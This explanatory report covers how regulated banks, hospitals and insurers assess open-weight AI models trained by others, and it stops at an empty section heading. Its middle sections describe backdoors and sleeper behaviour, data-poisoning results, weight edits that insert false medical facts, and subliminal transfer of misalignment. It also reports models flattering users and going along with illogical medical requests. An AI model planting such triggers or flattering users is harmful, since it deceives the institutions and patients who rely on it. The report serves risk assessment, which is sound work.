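# Assessing third-party AI model weights in banks, hospitals and insurers

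## What are model weights, and how do regulated institutions come to depend on them?

Banks, hospitals and insurers that want to use a large language model (software that reads and produces text) rarely train one themselves. Instead, they run, adapt or pay for access to a model that another organisation has trained, often in another country. They then depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. Regulated institutions answer to supervisors, customers and patients for what their systems do, but even an institution that stores all the weights on its own disks may not know how they were produced.

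Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights, layer after layer, mostly by multiplying and adding, and the last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. At the start of training the weights are random. A training program runs text through the model, computes an error L that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed, and shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

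w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule and repeat it over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a single weight does not normally stand for a fact or rule that a reviewer could look up. An auditor can read the source code of ordinary banking software line by line, but would learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights that way.

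An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The download usually includes the weight files, a short configuration file describing the model's architecture, the tokeniser that splits up the text, a licence, and a "model card" in which the developer summarises the model's purpose and test scores. It usually leaves out the training data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are intermediate versions the developer saved during training. The institution can therefore run the model, test it and examine any of its weights, but it cannot repeat the training or compare the model before and after a particular stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of managing these models needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

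### How one model becomes another

Few institutions run a model exactly as its first developer made it. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning uses the same update rule as the original training but starts from finished weights instead of random ones, and it can take very little data and computing time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo fine-tuning that developers had designed to resist tampering. These low requirements also make it practical for a bank to adapt a model to its own documents and house style.

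Quantisation means storing weights at lower numerical precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights fills about 64 gigabytes. At 4 bits it fills about 16, but each weight can then take only 16 values before being multiplied by a scaling factor that a group of weights shares, so nearly all the weights change slightly. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory as the requirement for a model of this size, which is enough only if the hospital quantises it. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its weights differ from those the developer tested.

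In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 with 671 billion weights, together with distilled versions as small as 1.5 billion. The name on the smaller versions is a little misleading, because DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning two other companies' existing models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on text that R1 had written. A hospital that runs "DeepSeek 70B", for example, is using weights that Meta trained first and DeepSeek then fine-tuned.

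A base model is the model someone starts from, and a derivative is anything made from it by further training, merging or compression. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. For example, Gao reported in *Singapore's SEA-LION AI model built on Alibaba Qwen signals shift from Meta* that Singaporean developers built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Suppose a software firm then quantises that model, packages it for a particular make of server and uploads the result, and a bank downloads this third version because it fits its existing hardware. The bank now relies on training decisions by two organisations and a conversion by a third, and it may never have dealt with any of them. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight supply chains as having many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, and point out that this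 makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

### Four routes into an institution

Weights reach an institution by direct download, through a cloud provider, inside a vendor's product, or as a service that the developer runs. These routes differ in who holds the data and who can change the model, which are not always the same party.

With a direct download, the institution copies the weights onto machines it controls. Prompts, documents and answers stay on those machines, and only the institution can alter the model. The drawback is that if the developer later finds a fault, withdrawing the files from its download page and publishing a better version won't change a bank's existing copy. Someone at the bank has to replace it.

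A cloud provider can host the same open weights and sell access to them. Customer data then passes through the provider's machines, and the contract determines what the provider may keep. The provider also chooses the version, the numerical precision and the surrounding software, so it can change what the institution receives. The original developer has no part in these choices and need not see any data. *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, an account by the cloud company Nebius of its own customer, describes such a case. The digital bank Revolut ran its financial-crime agents on closed models until rising use made them too expensive, then tried open models on Nebius's platform. DeepSeek R1 could not take in enough text at once, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ran into unstable quotas, so Revolut settled on the later Kimi K2.5, at roughly a third of the cost.

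In the third route, which is the hardest for the institution to see, a vendor sells a product built on someone else's weights. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that NCS, a Singaporean technology firm, had put Qwen models into its own products, including an assistant called NCS GPT. Where the data sits depends on whether the product runs on the customer's servers or the vendor's. The vendor chooses the model and can swap it in an update, and the buyer may never learn which model it is. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, did not at first disclose its base model to users.

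When an institution uses the developer's own remote service, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or has chosen. The developer receives the data, under the terms of the contract, and can change the model for every customer at once. This lets the developer undo a harmful update. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, learned from outside evaluation that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. But customers of a remote service also have to accept changes they did not ask for, and their access may depend on where their staff work. According to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026), the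 bank blocked its Hong Kong employees from using Claude, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic, in June 2026, two months after a similar move by Goldman Sachs.

### Who is running open weights

The best-documented bank is OCBC, one of the largest in Southeast Asia. In August 2025 The Asia Business Daily's *Silicon Valley on Edge* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OCBC had built about 30 internal tools on open models, using Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to write computer code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. Donald MacDonald, who heads OCBC's data office, confirmed the practice to Mitchell (2025) in *OCBC's 20-year data & AI innovation journey*. He said that more than 30 generative AI applications were in production, many of them using very sensitive information that the bank did not want "going outside our firewall". He gave cost as a second reason,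 saying that a single contact-centre application would have cost $3 million in public cloud fees. MacDonald spoke only of open-source models in general, so the Journal's report is the source for the bank's use of Qwen and DeepSeek.

In an interview for Oliver Wyman's *3 Key Focus Areas For Rapid Adoption Of Generative AI*, OCBC said it first used language models in 2019, when it analysed news with BERT and FinBERT, two early models, to spot bonds at risk of default. The Edge Singapore reported that the bank's data scientists worked almost exclusively with open models, which then included Meta's Llama 3.2 and the French Mixtral, and tested new releases in an internal sandbox. OCBC has written that its coding assistant, Wingman, took two weeks to build on open-source software and went live in May 2023. Alibaba had not yet released Qwen. If Wingman now runs on Qwen, the bank has replaced the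 model without renaming the tool, and a record that lists only tools would not show the change.

Revolut, which rents Kimi from Nebius, also runs downloaded weights. KIberblick's *Revolut hostet seine Coding-KI jetzt selbst* (2026) summarises an October 2026 talk in which David Abitbol, the bank's head of AI infrastructure, described the set-up. Since April 2026 Revolut has hosted GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 56 Nvidia processors that serve about 2,000 engineers, at a tenth of the previous bill. Abitbol recommends 4-bit quantisation on this hardware. He sees no data problem in Chinese weights, provided that a company takes only the weights and runs them on its own machines in a country with equivalent data protection. He also says that a person always approves the coding agents' work. His argument about data seems right, but it does not show whether the model writes sound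 code, which depends on the weights wherever they run.

Hale (2026), in *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*, covered the same move under a headline claiming that Revolut had cut out Claude entirely. But KIberblick reports that Revolut still uses closed models as exceptions and that, because GLM-5.3 handles only text, a router sends images to another model, such as Google's Gemini. Revolut is thus using three of the four routes at once and doesn't depend on a single model.

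Hospitals in China adopted open weights faster than any bank. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals by June 2025, based on a search of the hospitals' websites and official WeChat accounts. The first dated from 10 February, less than a month after the release that the paper uses as its starting point, and 37 were in place within a month of that first deployment. At least 64% ran privately, and the hospitals did not disclose where the rest ran. Of the deployments, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatment or medication. Yet only 36% of the disclosures clearly indicated any assessment before deployment, 22% gave results, and none explained how the hospital had tested the model. Hospitals may have tested more than they published, since a WeChat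 announcement is closer to publicity than to a validation report. But none of the 27 outside studies that Jiang and colleagues found had assessed a model as a hospital had deployed it.

Lv and colleagues, whose survey covers the first two months, name individual hospitals. Peking Union Medical College Hospital ran the full 671-billion-weight R1 on its own premises, and every hospital in the survey whose set-up was known hosted locally, partly because of policy and partly because stripping patient records of identifying details is difficult. Neurosurgeons at Peking Union give a similar reason in Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*, where data privacy comes first among the obstacles to clinical use. Money decided the version. Lv and colleagues put the full model at 2 million yuan a year or more and the 32-billion version at 100,000 to 300,000.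 Of ten regional and smaller hospitals in their sample, eight ran the 32- or 70-billion versions, which means that most of these "DeepSeek" hospitals were in fact running derivatives of Qwen or Llama. Some models also came through a vendor. The First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University developed a model for peritoneal dialysis with Digital Health China Technologies, which combined its own system with DeepSeek. (That company appears among the affiliations of the survey's authors, so their optimism about such products needs some discounting.)

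Much less public information is available about insurers. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026) reported that Travelers, an American insurer, announced a proprietary model called TravelersLLM in mid-2026. A company can own a model that it fine-tuned from someone else's open weights, so the announcement is not evidence for or against Travelers having used them. OCBC's group includes the insurer Great Eastern, and open weights could plausibly reach an insurer through a shared data office, but MacDonald did not say which tools Great Eastern uses.

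Despite these examples, Chinese open weights are not the norm. IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China* (2026) put use among German companies at 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen. Those figures cover all industries and probably miss models that companies don't know they use, such as a Qwen derivative inside a vendor's assistant. Still, OCBC and Revolut look like early adopters, and China's top hospitals are a special case.

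### Two kinds of risk management

Third-party risk management is the process by which an institution selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves outside suppliers. It is needed because a bank remains responsible for any task it hands to a supplier. Before signing, staff look into the supplier's finances, security and subcontractors. The contract then gives the bank rights, such as auditing the supplier and receiving prompt notice of incidents, and an exit plan covers what happens if the supplier fails or the bank wants to leave. Model weights fall under this process because a defect in the developer's work becomes a defect in the bank's. The process works more or less as intended for a remote service or a cloud host, but a direct download typically comes with no contract beyond a standard licence, and no one at the developer is obliged to answer the bank's questions. The licence itself may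 also need legal review. GLM-5.3's has a special clause for providers with revenue above $10 billion, which KIberblick calls meaningless for normal companies, but the largest banks and insurers exceed that figure and their lawyers would want to check whether the clause applies to them. Open weights do make it easier to leave a supplier. An OCBC representative told the Journal that the bank uses several models to avoid dependence on one and switches when it finds one it prefers.

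Model risk management is the process by which an institution validates, approves and monitors the models it relies on. Banks developed it for models such as credit scores and estimates of trading losses, where a flaw can lose money for years before anyone notices. People who did not build the model examine its design and data, compare its outputs with what happened, set limits on its use and repeat the checks regularly. OCBC has a model management platform for this purpose, which MacDonald described in Forrester's *OCBC's Journey To Becoming A Generative AI Pioneer*. OCBC's *Creating Value Through AI* states that the bank regularly reviews all its AI models for accuracy and tests them for bias. Model weights fall under this process because they are the model. A validator would normally begin with the training data and the reasons behind the design, but a download leaves out most of this information.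 Each time a bank fine-tunes or quantises the weights, it also produces a new derivative that earlier test results describe only approximately.

In many institutions, different departments handle these two processes, and both can miss downloaded weights. The procurement team may never hear of a model that nobody had to buy, while the validators concentrate on the application and assume that someone else has already vetted the base model.

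## What could be wrong with weights that someone else trained?

An outsider may have tampered with a downloaded model's training data, the developer may have deliberately planted a fault, or a firm that later handled the model may have altered the finished weights. Quite often the developer has simply trained a weak or slanted model. A model trained on another model's output can also pick up that model's faults. The evidence for some of these faults is much stronger than for others.

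| Who causes the fault | When | What goes wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Before or during training, by getting rigged text into the data | The model learns false facts or a backdoor | Shown in experiments; whether code flaws tailored to each program can be planted as durably through pretraining data is an open question |
| The developer, on purpose | At any stage of training | The model contains a backdoor | A harmless, openly disclosed example exists in a released model; harmful ones shown in experiments |
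| A middleman | After release | The copy lacks safeguards, or contains false facts or a backdoor | Copies without safeguards are in circulation; a doctored copy went online as a demonstration |
| The developer, by accident | At any stage of training | The model makes errors, flatters users or treats groups unequally | Found in released models |
| A developer who trains on another model's output | During distillation or fine-tuning | The model inherits an unwanted trait | Shown in experiments |

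A download can also contain a malicious program. This is a different problem, because the program attacks the computer that opens the file and need not affect the model's answers. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count of 400 models with such code among more than a million on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing weights.

### Backdoors, triggers and sleeper behaviour

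A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that appears only in response to a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. The trigger could be a phrase, a file name or a date. The model behaves like any other unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the response the attacker chose.

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort alerts about suspicious payments. (This case and the hospital and insurer cases below are invented.) The model reads each payment's reference text and recommends closing the alert or passing it to an investigator. A backdoored model could handle ordinary alerts well but recommend closing any alert whose reference text contained a certain innocent-looking phrase. Anyone who knew the phrase could type it into a payment and move money past the bank's controls.

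An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. A validator typically runs the model on a sample of realistic cases and counts the correct answers. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger phrase occurs once in a million cases, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it does, one wrong answer would lower the accuracy score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the validator would likely take it for a normal mistake. If only the attacker uses the phrase, no sample of cases from before the attack will contain it, however large the sample is.

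The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, planted a harmless backdoor that anyone can study. They added it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. It worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other possible word orders, and about 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. A trigger can therefore work without an exact match. Gaperon shows that a developer can release a usable model with a working backdoor, but it doesn't show how often developers do so in secret.

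Sleeper behaviour is unwanted behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary tests and appears later. If someone planted it, it is called a backdoor. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, backdoors survived later safety training. Sleeper behaviour can also arise unplanned, when training links unwanted behaviour to some feature of the input that nobody thought to test.

### Poisoned training data

Developers pretrain models largely on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. That share would be an impractical amount of text for a large model, which suggested that larger models were safer.

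In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a particular keyword.

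To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is improbable given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The attack counted as successful if the keyword produced a rise of more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended training with rises above 200 and still wrote normally without the keyword. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

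In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

The pretraining result is easy to overstate. The model produced gibberish, a nuisance that users notice at once, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output language. In its summary of the study, Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails. Earlier researchers had found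 such behaviour harder to plant.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more harmful response, a command that fetches and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent.

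The poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt contained no trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect them. The file-path trigger seems more worrying for a bank, because the bank's own systems could supply the path during normal work, without the attacker sending anything.

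However, this attack used far more poisoned text, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens or roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the finished agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents is for making a raw model produce gibberish, and a harmful action that works dependably in a finished agent seems to need many more, at least with the methods tried so far.

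It is still unclear how this attack scales. If it needs a fixed share of the data, an outsider poisoning a model trained on ten trillion tokens would have to supply ten billion of them, which is hard to imagine. But at a constant share the attack grew stronger with model size, so a large model might need a smaller share. The experiments also tested only a fixed command, so it is unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could just as durably make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

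Post-training data is smaller and harder for outsiders to reach, but a contractor who writes some of it could have a larger effect with fewer examples. In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set included 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. With about 90 of them (2%) poisoned, the attack succeeded on over 90% of prompts that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

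Poisoning doesn't have to involve a trigger. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where members of the team work, altering as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. Scores on standard benchmarks, including the common medical ones, did not reveal the poisoned models. This is probably because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions and can catch a planted falsehood only if one of them touches on it.

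As a partial remedy, Alber and colleagues checked each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. A hospital could run it on any model, whatever the source of the misinformation. Benchmarks can also miss poisoning introduced during fine-tuning. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, models fine-tuned on poisoned samples scored about the same on three medical benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean ones.

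### Altered and repackaged weights

A middleman can change a model without being involved in its original training. Casper and colleagues argue that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors. They report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have identified variants made specifically for malicious tasks. Many of the models with disabled safeguards have words like "uncensored" in their names, so a hospital is unlikely to pick one by mistake. The greater danger is that someone builds a derivative of such a model and drops the word from the name.

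Changes to individual facts are harder to spot. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts and tested the method on 1,025 of them. The model repeated the falsehoods but kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A middleman could use such a method to raise the maximum dose that a model gives for one drug, then upload the result as a compressed version. Because the model could still have a familiar name and the expected test scores, a hospital might learn of the change only when a doctor or pharmacist questioned a dose.

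*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a version of the open model GPT-J that someone altered and uploaded to Hugging Face to show that this was possible. A middleman can also damage a model by accident, for example through careless quantisation, and then publish it with the original developer's test results.

### Weak and slanted models

Most faults arise without an attacker, and every institution should expect some of them. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users in a way the company had not intended.

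Excessive agreeableness is also a problem in medicine. The 2025 study *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested language models with a dataset of 550 common drugs, each listed under its brand and generic names. The models did not reliably resist illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to identify a request as wrong. So a high score on a medical knowledge test does not show that a model will use that knowledge when a hurried doctor asks a badly framed question.

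A model's slant can come from its training data, the people who rated its answers or a deliberate choice by its developer, such as the political restrictions in some Chinese models. Insurers may be more concerned with everyday slants. For example, a model that sorts claims might treat letters in imperfect English as less credible and send more of them to the fraud team. Honest customers would wait longer for their money and the insurer could face complaints of discrimination, even though nobody had tampered with the model. This fault doesn't depend on a secret trigger, so the insurer can find it by submitting the same claim in different wordings. But an average accuracy score could hide it, particularly if few of the test letters come from the affected group.

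### Traits inherited from another model

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on more than its visible content. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). The fuller version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports experiments in which a teacher model with some trait wrote data unrelated to that trait. A filter removed anything that hinted at the trait, and a student model then trained on the rest.

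In the best-known case, the researchers told the teacher to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Filtered computer code also passed on preferences.

A more troubling experiment used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning that it endorsed harmful or antisocial acts. Students trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison students. The researchers also trained students on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after removing every solution that was wrong or looked suspicious. These students gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for the comparison group.

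The mathematics makes this less mysterious. Let the teacher and student start with identical weights, and let training shift the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student reduces the squared difference by one step of gradient descent of size η, its weights shift by

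Δ_S = η · Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the overlap between the two shifts is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction and nearly always moves partly along it, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned. This is a simple case of the theorem that Cloud and colleagues prove. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise J and the meaning of each weight would differ between them. It also covers only one small training step, so it explains why a trait can pass from teacher to student but does not predict how strongly.

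In experiments, number sequences written by a teacher model passed on its preferences to a student when both had the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. The exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. DeepSeek's distilled models had a different base from their teacher, so hidden transfer should be weak in them, though a student can still copy anything its teacher wrote openly. The risk is greater when a vendor uses one copy of a model to write training data for another copy.

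Newer results have loosened the condition a little. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training, and in a few percent of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The paper also cites work in which ordinary language, rather than numbers, carried a trait between model families.

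Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined open-weight models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of that addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training but in only 12.9% without any prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. This sensitivity makes subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker, but it also means that testers could miss a trait in their own set-up that later appears in the institution's.

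Favourite animals and trees are very simple traits, a limitation the original researchers acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. Researchers have yet to study how a complex habit, such as favouring one company's products in financial advice, might pass between models.

Inherited traits can also become sleeper behaviour, which appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without the name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone did not show whether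 German went with the name or with the task of writing lists, and that the clean lists, which had the same task without the German, ruled out the task.

The same thing happened with a safety technique in which some developers add an explicit request for cheating to training examples that contain cheating, hoping that the model won't cheat when nobody asks. Clarke and colleagues found that mixing such examples with clean ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt included that request, but didn't change the rate under a normal prompt. These experiments weaken a supplier's assurance that it screened each dataset separately and found each one harmless. They don't show that a bank would activate a dormant fault by fine-tuning a finished model on its own clean documents, because in all of them the clean and poisoned data went into a single training run.

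## What do the rules for banks and insurers require?

Financial regulators generally hold an institution responsible for the models it uses, whoever trained them, but they rarely specify how to examine the weights. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which mentions tampering with pre-trained models but treats only a few financial uses as high-risk. In April 2026, American bank regulators left generative AI out of their guide to validating models. Most other rules assume that the institution has a supplier it can question, which a bank doesn't have if it downloads free weights.

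### American guidance on model risk

From 2011, American banks validated their models under SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew a handbook booklet and three older bulletins, including one from 1997 on credit scoring.

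The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it has many complex models or does business that a community bank normally wouldn't. Otherwise, the agencies let smaller banks use practices that suit their size.

SR 26-2 isn't binding, even on large banks, because the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they say they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The "unsafe or unsound" standard is an old one that lets a regulator intervene when a bank has broken no specific rule. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule on this standard, issued jointly with the FDIC. Their October 2025 proposal mostly confined the term to practices that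 had caused, or were likely to cause, material financial harm. Under such a test, an examiner would struggle to act against a bank that had never checked its weights for a backdoor but had not yet lost any money.

SR 26-2 keeps the usual parts of validation: a review of the model's design and data, which it calls conceptual soundness, a comparison of outputs with outcomes, and monitoring. Validators need the expertise and independence to criticise the model objectively, and enough standing to get it changed. Where a theoretical review isn't practical, the agencies accept other evidence, such as comparison with another model. A bank that downloads a classifier for loan defaults can monitor it and compare its outputs with outcomes, though that comparison would probably miss a backdoor. The bank will struggle to review conceptual soundness because it doesn't have the training data.

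The section on vendors covers "data, parameter values, or complete models" from third parties, and a language model's parameter values are mostly its weights. The agencies recognise that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but say the same principles still apply. A bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, keep checking that it remains reliable, and document and evaluate any customisation, which would include fine-tuning.

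The 2011 letter was stricter in one respect, as it told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed and tested the product. The 2026 text calls for the bank to develop an understanding but doesn't specify where the information should come from. This suits a free download better, since there is no vendor to provide evidence, but it doesn't help the bank get the missing information.

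The guidance does not cover most of the models in question, though. In another footnote, the agencies call generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as sending a payment, on a user's behalf) "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both. The bank's own risk management has to determine the controls for them. If an American bank used FinBERT to spot bonds at risk of default, as OCBC did in Singapore, the guidance would probably apply, because FinBERT classifies text rather than writing it. The guidance would not apply if the bank used Qwen to write computer code.

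Some models are hard to classify, such as a version of Qwen that a bank has fine-tuned to output only a probability of default. It fits SR 26-2's definition of a model, which is a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. But the exclusion applies to generative models, whatever their use, and Qwen is a generative model. The safer reading is that the bank should validate it like any other credit model, because a lending decision depends on its output.

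The agencies want banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, since several models may rely on the same data or method. This is useful even where the guidance doesn't apply. At OCBC, for example, many tools reportedly share a few open model families, so a fault in one family could affect several tools at once.

### What examiners may ask about generative AI

When the agencies excluded generative AI, they promised a request for information about banks' use of it "in the near future". In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned. Such a request only gathers comments and imposes no duties, so publishing it would not by itself close the gap, but it would be the first sign of what might close it. Banks should check the Federal Register for it before they rely on the current position. The OCC knows about the technical problem. Goodwin's *OCC Report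 Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report from the spring that listed data poisoning, lack of explainability and validation difficulties among the challenges of advanced AI.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the White House's new name for all AI, not just a more powerful kind. The framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to focus more on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it than on its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

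According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider provenance, the documented origin and history of the weights, as one factor when it ranks the risk of a use. The bank may also record the provenance of each system in its inventory. The framework includes the integrity of data and models under cybersecurity. The same summary notes that a bank may adapt its validation where it relies on third-party models or on models that change continuously.

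Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks, and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. So an examiner can ask where a model's weights came from, but the bank has no stated duty to know. A bank would be unwise to rely on that, because the OCC still expects safe and sound conduct and treats AI as adding to operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank that couldn't name the model behind its payment controls would struggle to show that it understood its operational risk.

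Most American banks answer to a state agency as well as a federal one. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published its own examination playbook, with questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. It could reach many small banks below the $30 billion line. The US Treasury also released an AI risk management framework for financial services in February 2026, which adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology into more than 200 control objectives. Firms adopt it voluntarily, so a bank can use it as a checklist, but it gives examiners no grounds for a penalty.

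Ordinary law still applies when a bank or insurer uses a third-party model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person, a scorecard or a downloaded language model made the decision.

### Third-party guidance without a third party

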